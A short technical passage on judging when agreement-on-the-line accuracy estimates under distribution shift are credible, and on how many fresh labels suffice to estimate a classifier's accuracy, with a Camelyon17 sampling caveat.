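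The estimate is most credible when the new data come from a mild corruption or a repeat of the original data collection, and when the networks have different starting weights and their agreements lie close to a line. An R² of 0.95 is a sensible minimum, provided the ID agreements cover a wide range. The developer also needs some reason to believe that the labelling rule has not changed.

If a mistake would have serious consequences, it is safer to label a small random sample. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that, for any classifier and distribution, the number of fresh labels needed grows only as log(1/δ)/α², where α is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. If a classifier's accuracy is near 85%, about 200 labelled inputs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This assumes independent examples, so for data like Camelyon17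 the sample should cover as many slides as possible.
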